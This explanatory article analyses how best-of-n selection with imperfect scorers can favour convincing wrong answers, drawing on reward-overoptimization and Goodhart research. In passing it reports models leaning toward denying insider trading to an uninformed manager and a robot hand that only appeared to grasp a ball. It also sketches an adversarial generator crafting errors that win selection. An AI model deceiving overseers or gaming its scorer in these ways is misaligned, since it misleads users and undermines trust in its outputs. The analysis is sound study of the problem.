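# Does choosing the best-scoring of many AI outputs favour persuasive falsehoods?

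## What is best-of-n selection, and what would it mean for it to favour persuasive falsehoods?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to improve a language model's output without further training. The model writes several answers to the same question, a second system scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method relies on the randomness in how language models write. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software draws one, so ten requests for the same proof can produce ten different proofs, some of them valid. Developers use the method for mathematics, code and chat, and when training new models.

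The score only approximates what the user wants, such as a correct proof or an accurate summary, so a wrong answer can outscore a right one. It is well established that this sometimes happens. How often it happens, and whether drawing more answers makes it more or less common, depends on the task and the scorer.

### The procedure

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n selection in three steps. First, the generator, the language model that writes the candidates, independently produces n answers, y₁ to yₙ, to a question x. Next, a scorer r gives each answer yᵢ a score, r(x, yᵢ). Finally, the procedure returns the answer with the highest score. The generator's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. The scorer is meant to measure what is called true quality, which depends on the task and might be agreement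 with human preference or whether a program passes its tests.

This example of one round with n = 4 uses a geometry question from *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for scorers (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The benchmark supplies one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Reasoning | Conclusion | Score |
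|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checks the angles against 90°, then checks for equal sides | Acute and scalene (correct) | 2.4 |
| B | Works through the angles point by point, one point being that 80° is greater than 90° | Obtuse | 3.1 |
| C | Notes that 80° is the largest angle and concludes from that | Obtuse | 1.9 |
| D | Defines an obtuse triangle correctly, then misapplies the definition to 80° | Obtuse | 1.2 |

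Best-of-4 returns B. Answers C and D have no effect on the result, and if A had scored 3.2, best-of-4 would have returned the right answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the general rule that best-of-n succeeds only when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

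Best-of-n selection is attractive because drawing more samples increases coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), coverage grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples doubles. A reliable scorer turns this coverage into accuracy. The model that generates the samples can also score them. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own candidates and found sustained improvement as they scaled up the sampling and checking.

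### What the scorer has to go on

Scorers differ in what they take in, and so in which errors they can miss.

| Scorer | Input | Output | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The question and the text of one answer | A number | Faults that its training data did not penalise |
| LLM judge (a general language model with grading instructions) | The question and one answer, or several side by side | A grade or a preference | Faults that the judging model cannot detect |
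| Verifier | The question and a solution, whole or step by step | An estimate of whether the solution is correct | Wrong steps that resemble right ones |
| Test suite | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Pass or fail | Wrong behaviour on all other inputs |
| Formal checker, such as Lean | A proof in a formal language | Accept or reject | A formal statement that does not match the original question |

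The categories overlap, since developers can either train a reward model or prompt a general model to serve as a verifier. A verifier that scores each step of a solution is called a process reward model.

Many of the experiments use reward models. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic procedure has marked one as better. They then fit the model so that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. This formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the scores. In the triangle example, B leads A by 0.7, so the predicted chance that B would win the comparison is about 67%. Truth affects the scores only to the extent that the people or procedures labelling the pairs favoured it.

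Selection also depends on how well a scorer ranks answers to the same question, which is narrower than what the usual accuracy checks measure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference grades across all prompts but only 0.27 within a single prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from telling prompts with generally good answers from prompts with generally poor ones. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, and achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

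Much of this weakness came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 grades and gave equal ones to two-thirds of the pairs, which left the choice to chance. When Landesberg showed the judge two answers side by side, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the 61% is somewhat inflated, but Landesberg used the same pairs for both formats. An LLM judge can thus fail because of how it is shown the answers, as well as because of what it is unable to detect.

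### Whole answers and single steps

In best-of-n, the generator finishes every answer before the scorer rates any of them. In other methods, the generator proposes several possible next steps, the scorer rates the unfinished solutions, and the search drops the low-rated ones and extends the rest.

Best-of-n is more limited than step-by-step search in how far it can shift the output. It chooses among answers the generator wrote without the scorer's guidance, so the probability of returning any particular answer is at most n times its probability in a single draw. With 16 candidates, a falsehood that the generator would produce once in a million attempts has a less than 16 in a million chance of being returned. Step-by-step search has a much looser limit because the multiplication can recur at every step. With four proposals at each of ten steps, the factor can in principle exceed a million.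 The scorer must also judge unfinished work, and a mistaken preference early on affects everything the generator writes afterwards. Results for one method therefore may not hold for the other.

### Persuasive falsehoods and three separate claims

A persuasive falsehood is an incorrect output that the scorer rates above the available correct ones, such as answer B in the triangle example. "Persuasive" is relative to the scorer, so a human reader might still spot the error at once.

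The definition excludes two common kinds of failure. In the first, all n answers are wrong, so no scorer could have selected a correct one. In the second, a correct and an incorrect answer tie for the highest score, and a random draw picks the incorrect one. All remaining failures require the scorer to rate an incorrect answer above a correct one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, for any generator and any n.

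The statement that best-of-n "favours" persuasive falsehoods can mean any of three things:

- (a) The selected output is sometimes wrong and convincing.
- (b) The errors that survive selection are more convincing than the generator's usual errors.
- (c) The selected output is wrong more often as n grows.

Establishing (a) requires counting the questions on which the scorer preferred a wrong answer even though the candidates included a correct one. The factuality questions in RewardBench 2 test this by giving the scorer one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model with the best overall result picked the accurate answer 84.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, did so 75.5% of the time. These figures are not estimates of failure rates in ordinary use, because Malik and colleagues obtained some of the inaccurate answers by instructing models to insert subtle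 errors.

Ordinary sampling gives a more direct measurement. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) drew 16 answers per question and ran a knockout tournament among them. In each match, a smaller model compared two answers on five aspects, such as logical soundness, and a vote decided which advanced. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the tournament never chose a wrong answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro when a correct one was among the 16. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it made this mistake on 13.7% of questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.7% with GPT-5.2.

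The GPT-5.2 figure understates the difficulty of selection. On 72% of the questions, none of that model's 16 answers was correct. On the other 28%, where the tournament could succeed, it chose wrongly about 45% of the time. It is hard to doubt (a), even though not all of these failures were persuasive falsehoods. Some matches ended in random tie-breaks, some correct answers had an unlucky draw in the bracket, and on a multiple-choice test a candidate can reach the right letter by bad reasoning.

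Testing (b) requires an evaluator that took no part in the selection, either a human reader or a different model. The scorer's own ratings cannot be used because best-of-n returns the top-rated answer, so a wrong winner never scores below the other wrong answers it competed against, and (b) would be true almost by construction. The evaluator would judge wrong answers that had won and, for the same questions, wrong answers drawn at random from the same generator, without knowing which were which. Claim (b) holds if the evaluator judges the winners correct more often.

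Yano and colleagues provide indirect evidence on (b). They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a generator. Incorrect answers had lower average scores than correct ones, but their scores were often more spread out. The wrong answers that selection would pick are the highest-scoring ones, and these can score far above a typical wrong answer. The scores don't show whether a human reader would also find them more convincing.

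Claim (c) concerns a trend, so testing it means holding the questions, generator and scorer fixed and tracking the share of wrong outputs as n rises. Theory alone does not determine whether that share rises or falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive four possible courses for true quality: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall on grade-school mathematics problems with one reward model, whose scores kept climbing while accuracy dropped. In Guan and Du's experiments, accuracy was higher with 16 candidates than with 8 in all eight combinations of generator and right-or-wrong task, though GPT-5.2 gained only about one question in 300 on Humanity's Last Exam. Claim (c) was therefore false over that range, although claim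 (a) was true in those experiments.

Counting persuasive falsehoods at different values of n would not test (c) either. At n = 1 there are none by definition, because a single wrong answer has no correct alternative. As n grows, more of the candidate sets contain a correct answer, so the number of correct answers passed over can rise even while the total number of errors falls. Also, (c) does not imply (b). A reward model that gives high scores for length alone could return more wrong answers as n grows, all of them long-winded and unlikely to convince a reader.

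### Selection without intent

Best-of-n selection could favour persuasive falsehoods without any intention to mislead. The generator writes each answer without access to the scores, and the scorer rates whatever it receives. The bias would come from picking the highest score, because the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used experiments to separate false outputs from motives. The experiments tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public, so an experimenter can read the probability of each possible answer before the software draws one. Each model received a twenty-line equipment log and yes-or-no questions that the log settled, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. In most of the tested states, the model gave the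 truthful answer the higher probability.

In one arm of the experiment, ordinary sampling from the model produced the answer. The sampling settings often excluded the less probable word, so the false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one in five sampled answers was false. In the other arm, an outside selector picked "Yes" or "No" at random, with no access to the log or the recipient and nothing to gain from a lie. It picked the false answer about 53% of the time.

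A fair coin would be wrong about half the time, so 53% is not evidence of a bias toward falsehood. The result shows that a false statement can reach the reader even when the model preferred the true one and nothing in the selection favoured deception. The figure does not estimate how often best-of-n fails, because a real scorer has some information about quality and usually does better than chance. But in best-of-n too, a wrong winner does not show that the generator preferred the wrong answer, since the generator did not make the final choice.

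Intent may still enter earlier, when the generator writes the candidates. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models played a trader who had acted on inside information. They leaned more toward denying the tip when their manager did not already know about it, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. A generator with this leaning would produce more misleading candidates, and the scorer would then determine how often one was selected.

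## Why does picking the highest score favour outputs that fool the scorer?

A score reflects both how good an answer is and how far the scorer misjudges it, so picking the highest score favours overrated answers as well as good ones. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the scorer is right on average.

The winner's curse explains why the winning score is too high. But an overrated winner can still be the best answer available, so the curse alone doesn't explain why drawing extra candidates would make the output worse.

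### How far the winning score overstates quality

Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning score is then too high by about 1.0 with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the scorer's error, so that the score is s = X + Z. The expected quality of an answer with score s is:

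E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

E means the average and Var means the variance, a measure of spread. The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and both normal, and approximately right if the error instead stays within a narrow band. The final fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.

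With both variances equal to 1, the winning score among 16 candidates averages 2.5 points above the mean, and the winner's true quality averages 1.25 points above it. With 64 candidates, the figures are about 3.3 and 1.7. Adding candidates therefore increases the overestimate but also improves the chosen answer.

This holds under the formula's assumptions whenever quality varies, because the fraction is then positive. Gao and colleagues conclude that true quality would always rise with the score if this were the only effect. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell as the score rose, so either the errors broke these assumptions or there was some other effect.

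*Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, describes this kind of error as the easiest to correct, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores (*Embedded Agency* (2019)). In best-of-n, discounting every score by the same fraction gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which answer wins. Discounting can change the winner only if the scorer is noisier about some answers than others.

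Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that drawing more candidates does no harm when the scorer's error is constant, because a scorer that adds the same amount to every answer ranks them exactly as a perfect scorer would.

### A small group of convincing errors

Accuracy can fall as n grows if errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose a generator's answers to a question come in three types:

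- 60% are correct and score 1.
- 38% are plainly wrong and score 0.
- 2% are wrong but highly convincing and score 2.

Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the candidates include at least one correct answer and no convincing error. The probability of drawing no convincing error is 0.98ⁿ, but this includes the 0.38ⁿ probability that every candidate is plainly wrong, so the accuracy is 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ.

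| n | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Convincing share of all errors | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 5% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 22% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 79% | 1.06 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | over 99.9% | 1.28 |
| 64 | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% | over 99.9% | 1.73 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 4. By then, only 2% of candidate sets consist entirely of plain errors, so further draws can do little to raise accuracy. Each further draw still has a 2% chance of being a convincing error, and a single convincing error in the set will be selected. The average winning score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the outputs were still improving.

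The errors become more convincing well before accuracy starts to fall. Between n = 1 and n = 4, accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of errors that are convincing rises from 5% to 79%. Claim (b) of the previous section, that the surviving errors are more convincing than usual, can therefore be true while claim (c), that errors become more frequent, is false. This assumes that the answers that convince human readers are the same ones that score highly.

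The effect on a reader depends on which errors that reader can catch. Someone who believes every answer is misled 40% of the time at n = 1 and 10% at n = 4. Someone who spots every plain error but no convincing one is misled 2% of the time at n = 1 and 8% at n = 4. Best-of-4 quadruples this more careful reader's risk of being misled, even though it makes the system much more accurate.

If the convincing errors become plain ones, so that 40% of answers score 0, accuracy with n candidates is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which reaches 97% at n = 4 and keeps rising toward 100%. If convincing errors instead become rarer, falling from 2% of answers to 0.2%, accuracy still declines, but later. It peaks at 98% at n = 7, then falls to 88% at n = 64 and 13% at n = 1,024. A check of 200 randomly drawn answers would miss these rarer errors about two times in three.

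### The top of the score range

Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves the general rule that, as n grows, accuracy on a question approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest score the generator can produce. In the example, every answer that scores 2 is wrong, so accuracy approaches zero. If scores vary continuously, the limit depends on the value that the ratio of correct to incorrect answers approaches as the score nears the top of its range.

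The usual way to test a scorer can miss this. The table below compares four invented scorers on a generator that is right 60% of the time. The second column shows how often each scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled at the top: the example above | 95% | 60% | 90% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
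| Mixed top: as above, but a tenth of the correct answers also score 2 | 95% | 60% | 91% | 82% | 75% | 75% |
| Rarely sure: a tenth of the correct answers score 1, everything else scores 0 | 55% | 60% | 67% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Never fooled: every correct answer scores 1, every wrong one 0 | 100% | 60% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The "fooled at the top" and "mixed top" scorers do almost equally well on the pairwise test, yet at n = 64 their accuracies are 27% and 75%. The "rarely sure" scorer does little better than chance on pairs but reaches 99% accuracy at n = 64, because the few answers it rates highly are all correct. It is still a poor choice when there are only 4 candidates.

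The same scorer can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines the outputs of many weaker scorers. On competition mathematics, picking the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when LLM judges picked the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per candidate.

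The bottom of the score range matters too, because it determines how true quality changes at small n. Khalaf and colleagues explain the four possible courses for true quality mentioned in the previous section by how scores relate to quality at the two ends of the range. Quality rises and then falls if higher scores mean better answers at the bottom of the range and worse answers at the top. They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, setting the score equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. True quality rose and then fell.

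In a worked example by Wahi with five possible outputs, the effect of picking the highest-scoring of n candidates depends on how common the overrated outputs are. When they make up 4% of draws, expected quality rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls toward 0.10 as n grows. When the scorer instead overrates a worthless output that makes up half of all draws, quality falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2. A trial with few candidates is therefore likely to miss rare faults.

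### How errors come to fill the top

Random scoring errors alone can give ordinary answers the highest scores if extreme errors are common enough. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how expected quality changes as the score required for selection rises, when the scorer's error is independent of quality. If the error has light tails, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. If the error has much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality eventually returns to the generator's average, because nearly every extreme score belongs to an ordinary answer with an extreme error.

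The same contrast appears when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose that 60% are correct, that a correct answer earns one extra point, and that the scorer adds independent noise. As n grows, accuracy approaches:

- 100% with normal noise.
- About 80% with exponential noise of mean 1, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails.
- 60%, the accuracy of a single draw, with heavy-tailed noise such as a power law.

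Independent noise can thus cancel the benefit of selection, but it cannot push accuracy below that of a single draw, because a correct answer is always more likely than a wrong one to score high. Accuracy can fall to 27%, as in the worked example, only if the scorer's errors depend on the answer, so that it overrates certain wrong answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimated how strict selection can be before heavy-tailed error in the score becomes a problem. If quality varies within fixed limits, the error follows a power law, and score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, they advise against selecting more strictly than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. When quality also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the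 error's, the harm began only when selecting around one answer in four million.

The outcome can be much worse when the scorer's error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. The worst answers have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they get the most extreme scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a similar case in which low-quality answers tend to receive larger errors and selection drives quality to its minimum.

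Dependence between quality and error does not always make quality decline under strict selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that if the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, stricter selection keeps improving quality, whether or not they are correlated. Under joint normality, expected quality is a linear function of the score, so it can rise or fall throughout but cannot rise and then fall.

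Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that quality keeps improving if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a scorer that is exact about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from middling answers, so quality eventually levels off. Kwa and colleagues say it levels off at the average, but the correct limit is one standard deviation above the average, because the best of the middling answers need the least luck to reach an extreme score.

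Evidence from real reward models led Kwa and colleagues to suspect that the models' errors depend on the quality of the output. They scored 16,000 generated texts with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution of scores. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although the team could not observe them directly. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

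### Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects

Researchers often describe these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, three of which matter most here.

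| Effect | What happens | Example in best-of-n | Needs an agent with its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The winner is good, but less good than its score suggests | No |
| Extremal | The link between score and quality changes at extreme scores | Most high scores are earned, but the very highest go to convincing errors | No |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the score | The generator writes wrong answers designed to win | Yes |

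Regressional effects arise with any imperfect score. They explain why the winning output tends to be worse than its score suggests, but under the formula's assumptions they don't explain why adding more candidates would make the output worse. The worked example shows an extremal effect, because an answer that scores 1 is correct and an answer that scores 2 is wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they measured to extremal effects, which they illustrate with answer length. If longer answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length in general. Picking the highest score then favours answers longer than almost any in that data, even though extra length no longer helps at that point.

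Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal effects, in which someone acts on a system and so changes the relationship between the measure and the goal, for example by padding an answer to raise its score. Best-of-n only chooses among finished answers, but Gao and colleagues note that it can have a similar result by favouring longer answers when length is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it.

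A generator with no aim of its own can therefore produce regressional and extremal effects under best-of-n, but not adversarial ones. It only has to write a convincing error occasionally, by chance, for best-of-n to select it. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were too weak to plan them, but they warned that more capable models might behave differently.

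An adversarial generator would change the mix of candidates but not the selection rule. If it made some of its plain errors convincing, so that convincing errors rose from 2% to 10% of all answers, best-of-4 accuracy would fall from 90% to 65% and best-of-16 accuracy from 72% to 19%. Accuracy on a single draw would still be 60%, so a test that only marked single answers right or wrong would not detect the change.

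## How does true quality change as n grows?

In most experiments with reward models, true quality rises over the first few candidates. Depending on the scorer, it may then keep rising across the whole range tested, or peak and fall, sometimes below the quality of a single draw.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers usually plot quality against the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the generator would normally write. For each answer, take the probability that best-of-n returns it, divide by its probability in a single draw, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the usual formula is:

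KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each score with its percentile u among the generator's answers, so an answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest draw, log u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

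| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL | Average winning score if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.3 |

Doubling n at most doubles the probability of returning any particular answer, so it adds at most log 2 (about 0.7) nats to the KL divergence from the original model. The exact increase is log 2 − 1/(2n). Going from 1 candidate to 2 adds 0.19 nats, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.69. Selection therefore gets stronger very slowly compared with the growth in compute needed to generate the answers.

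Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer scores 1 higher. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If its most likely answer has probability δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in 200 million, which is realistic for long answers but not for one-word answers.

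The square root of the KL divergence is useful because the winning score is roughly proportional to it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the highest of n normally distributed scores is on average close to √(2 log n) when n is large. In the table, the average winning score is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence in every row.

Scores with heavier tails can grow faster. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a limit of order (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and smaller for heavier ones. The result does not cover power laws, whose tails are too heavy. The limit applies only to the score, so true quality can still fall while the score stays within it.

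### The scaling law of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of how quality changes with n. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as true quality.

The generator, a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The team kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In best-of-n, a proxy then selected its highest-scoring answer, and the gold model scored that answer.

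The proxy's score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold scores:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. Its prediction held, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

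The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| n | d | Gain over a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
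| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is much gentler than in the previous section's example, where accuracy dropped from 90% at n = 4 to 27% at n = 64. Here, choosing from 60,000 candidates gives about the same quality as choosing from 4, so nearly all the extra computation is wasted, but the output is still better than a single draw.

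The best n is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 147 to about 1,400 candidates, and lowering it to 0.125 moves the peak to 24 million. This is because the KL divergence at the peak is proportional to 1/β², and n grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A developer who estimates β slightly wrong may choose an n that is off by a factor of ten, but the curve is so flat near the peak that this lowers quality only slightly.

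The formula can't hold for every n, because it implies that losses grow without limit, and a measure such as accuracy can't fall below zero.

### What moves the peak

With the generator and training data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so quality peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues interpreted β mainly as a measure of the extremal effects described in the previous section, and α as reflecting the regressional effects. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao, posting as leogao, replied that one kind of regressional effect can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

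More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at a similar n. The gap between proxy score and gold score was also nearly the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger generators.

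The team also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise the proxy's score. With reinforcement learning, the gold score took far more KL divergence to rise and then fall, and it followed a different formula, R = d(α − β log d). At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it works well for comparing values of n.

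### Lost quality and falsehood

The gold model was itself a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment measured lost quality according to that model, not falsehood. A true answer could lose gold score by being too long, and a false answer would have counted as good if the gold model scored it highly.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. In the online summary, leogao suggests that this mismatch may be most of what makes it hard to give AI systems the right objective.

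The measured losses could also be too small. The proxies and the gold model shared an architecture and came from the same family of language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. A falsehood that a proxy and the gold model both rated highly would not appear as a loss. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence for claim (c), that the selected output is wrong more often as n grows.

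### How many times quality can change direction

The curve that Gao and colleagues measured has one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that best-of-n can never produce more than one turning point. They assume that no two answers have the same score and that true quality stays within fixed limits. They then write quality as a function of the score percentile, r(u), which makes the expected quality of the winner:

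f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

f can have more than one turning point, contrary to their theorem, which states that f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the shape of r. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy rises from 20.9% at n = 1 to 21.8% at n = 2, falls to 8.5% at n = 8, climbs to about 70% at n = 255, and drops below 1% by n = 5,000. The proof applies a mathematical result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

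The conclusion holds if r itself has at most one turning point, for example when quality improves with score up to some level and then declines. This condition is plausible for many scorers, but a developer has to check it. If it fails, a drop in quality between 2 and 8 candidates does not rule out a large improvement at 200.

When the condition holds, quality takes one of four courses, depending on whether it rises or falls with the second candidate and whether it rises or falls at large n. Adding the second candidate raises quality exactly when quality and score percentile are positively correlated across the generator's answers, because f(2) − f(1) is twice their covariance. At large n, the direction depends on whether quality rises or falls with score at the very top of the score range.

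| Quality and score percentile are | At the top of the range, higher scores mean | Course of true quality | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | Better answers | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Positively correlated | Worse answers | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Negatively correlated | Better answers | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
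| Negatively correlated | Worse answers | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of r at the bottom of the range in place of the correlation. Strictly, that slope determines the direction of f only when n is close to zero, but best-of-n starts at n = 1. Suppose quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then declines steadily to 0 at the top. By their rule, the average quality of the selected output should rise and then fall as n grows, but it falls immediately, from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two.

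Their experiments with trained reward models followed the same design as Gao's. A generator with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 answers to each prompt, a larger reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies were much smaller. The team trained some proxies on data in which 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. In some runs, gold quality rose and then fell as n grew. Khalaf and colleagues also note that if a proxy disagrees with the gold model throughout, it is best to draw only one answer.

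### Limits on the loss

Huang and colleagues ask how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering, called the comparator. Their limit depends on two quantities:

- ε is the scorer's typical error, the square root of its mean squared error over the generator's answers.
- C measures how hard it is to imitate the comparator by sampling from the generator. It is the average, over the comparator's answers, of how many times likelier the comparator is than the generator to give each one.

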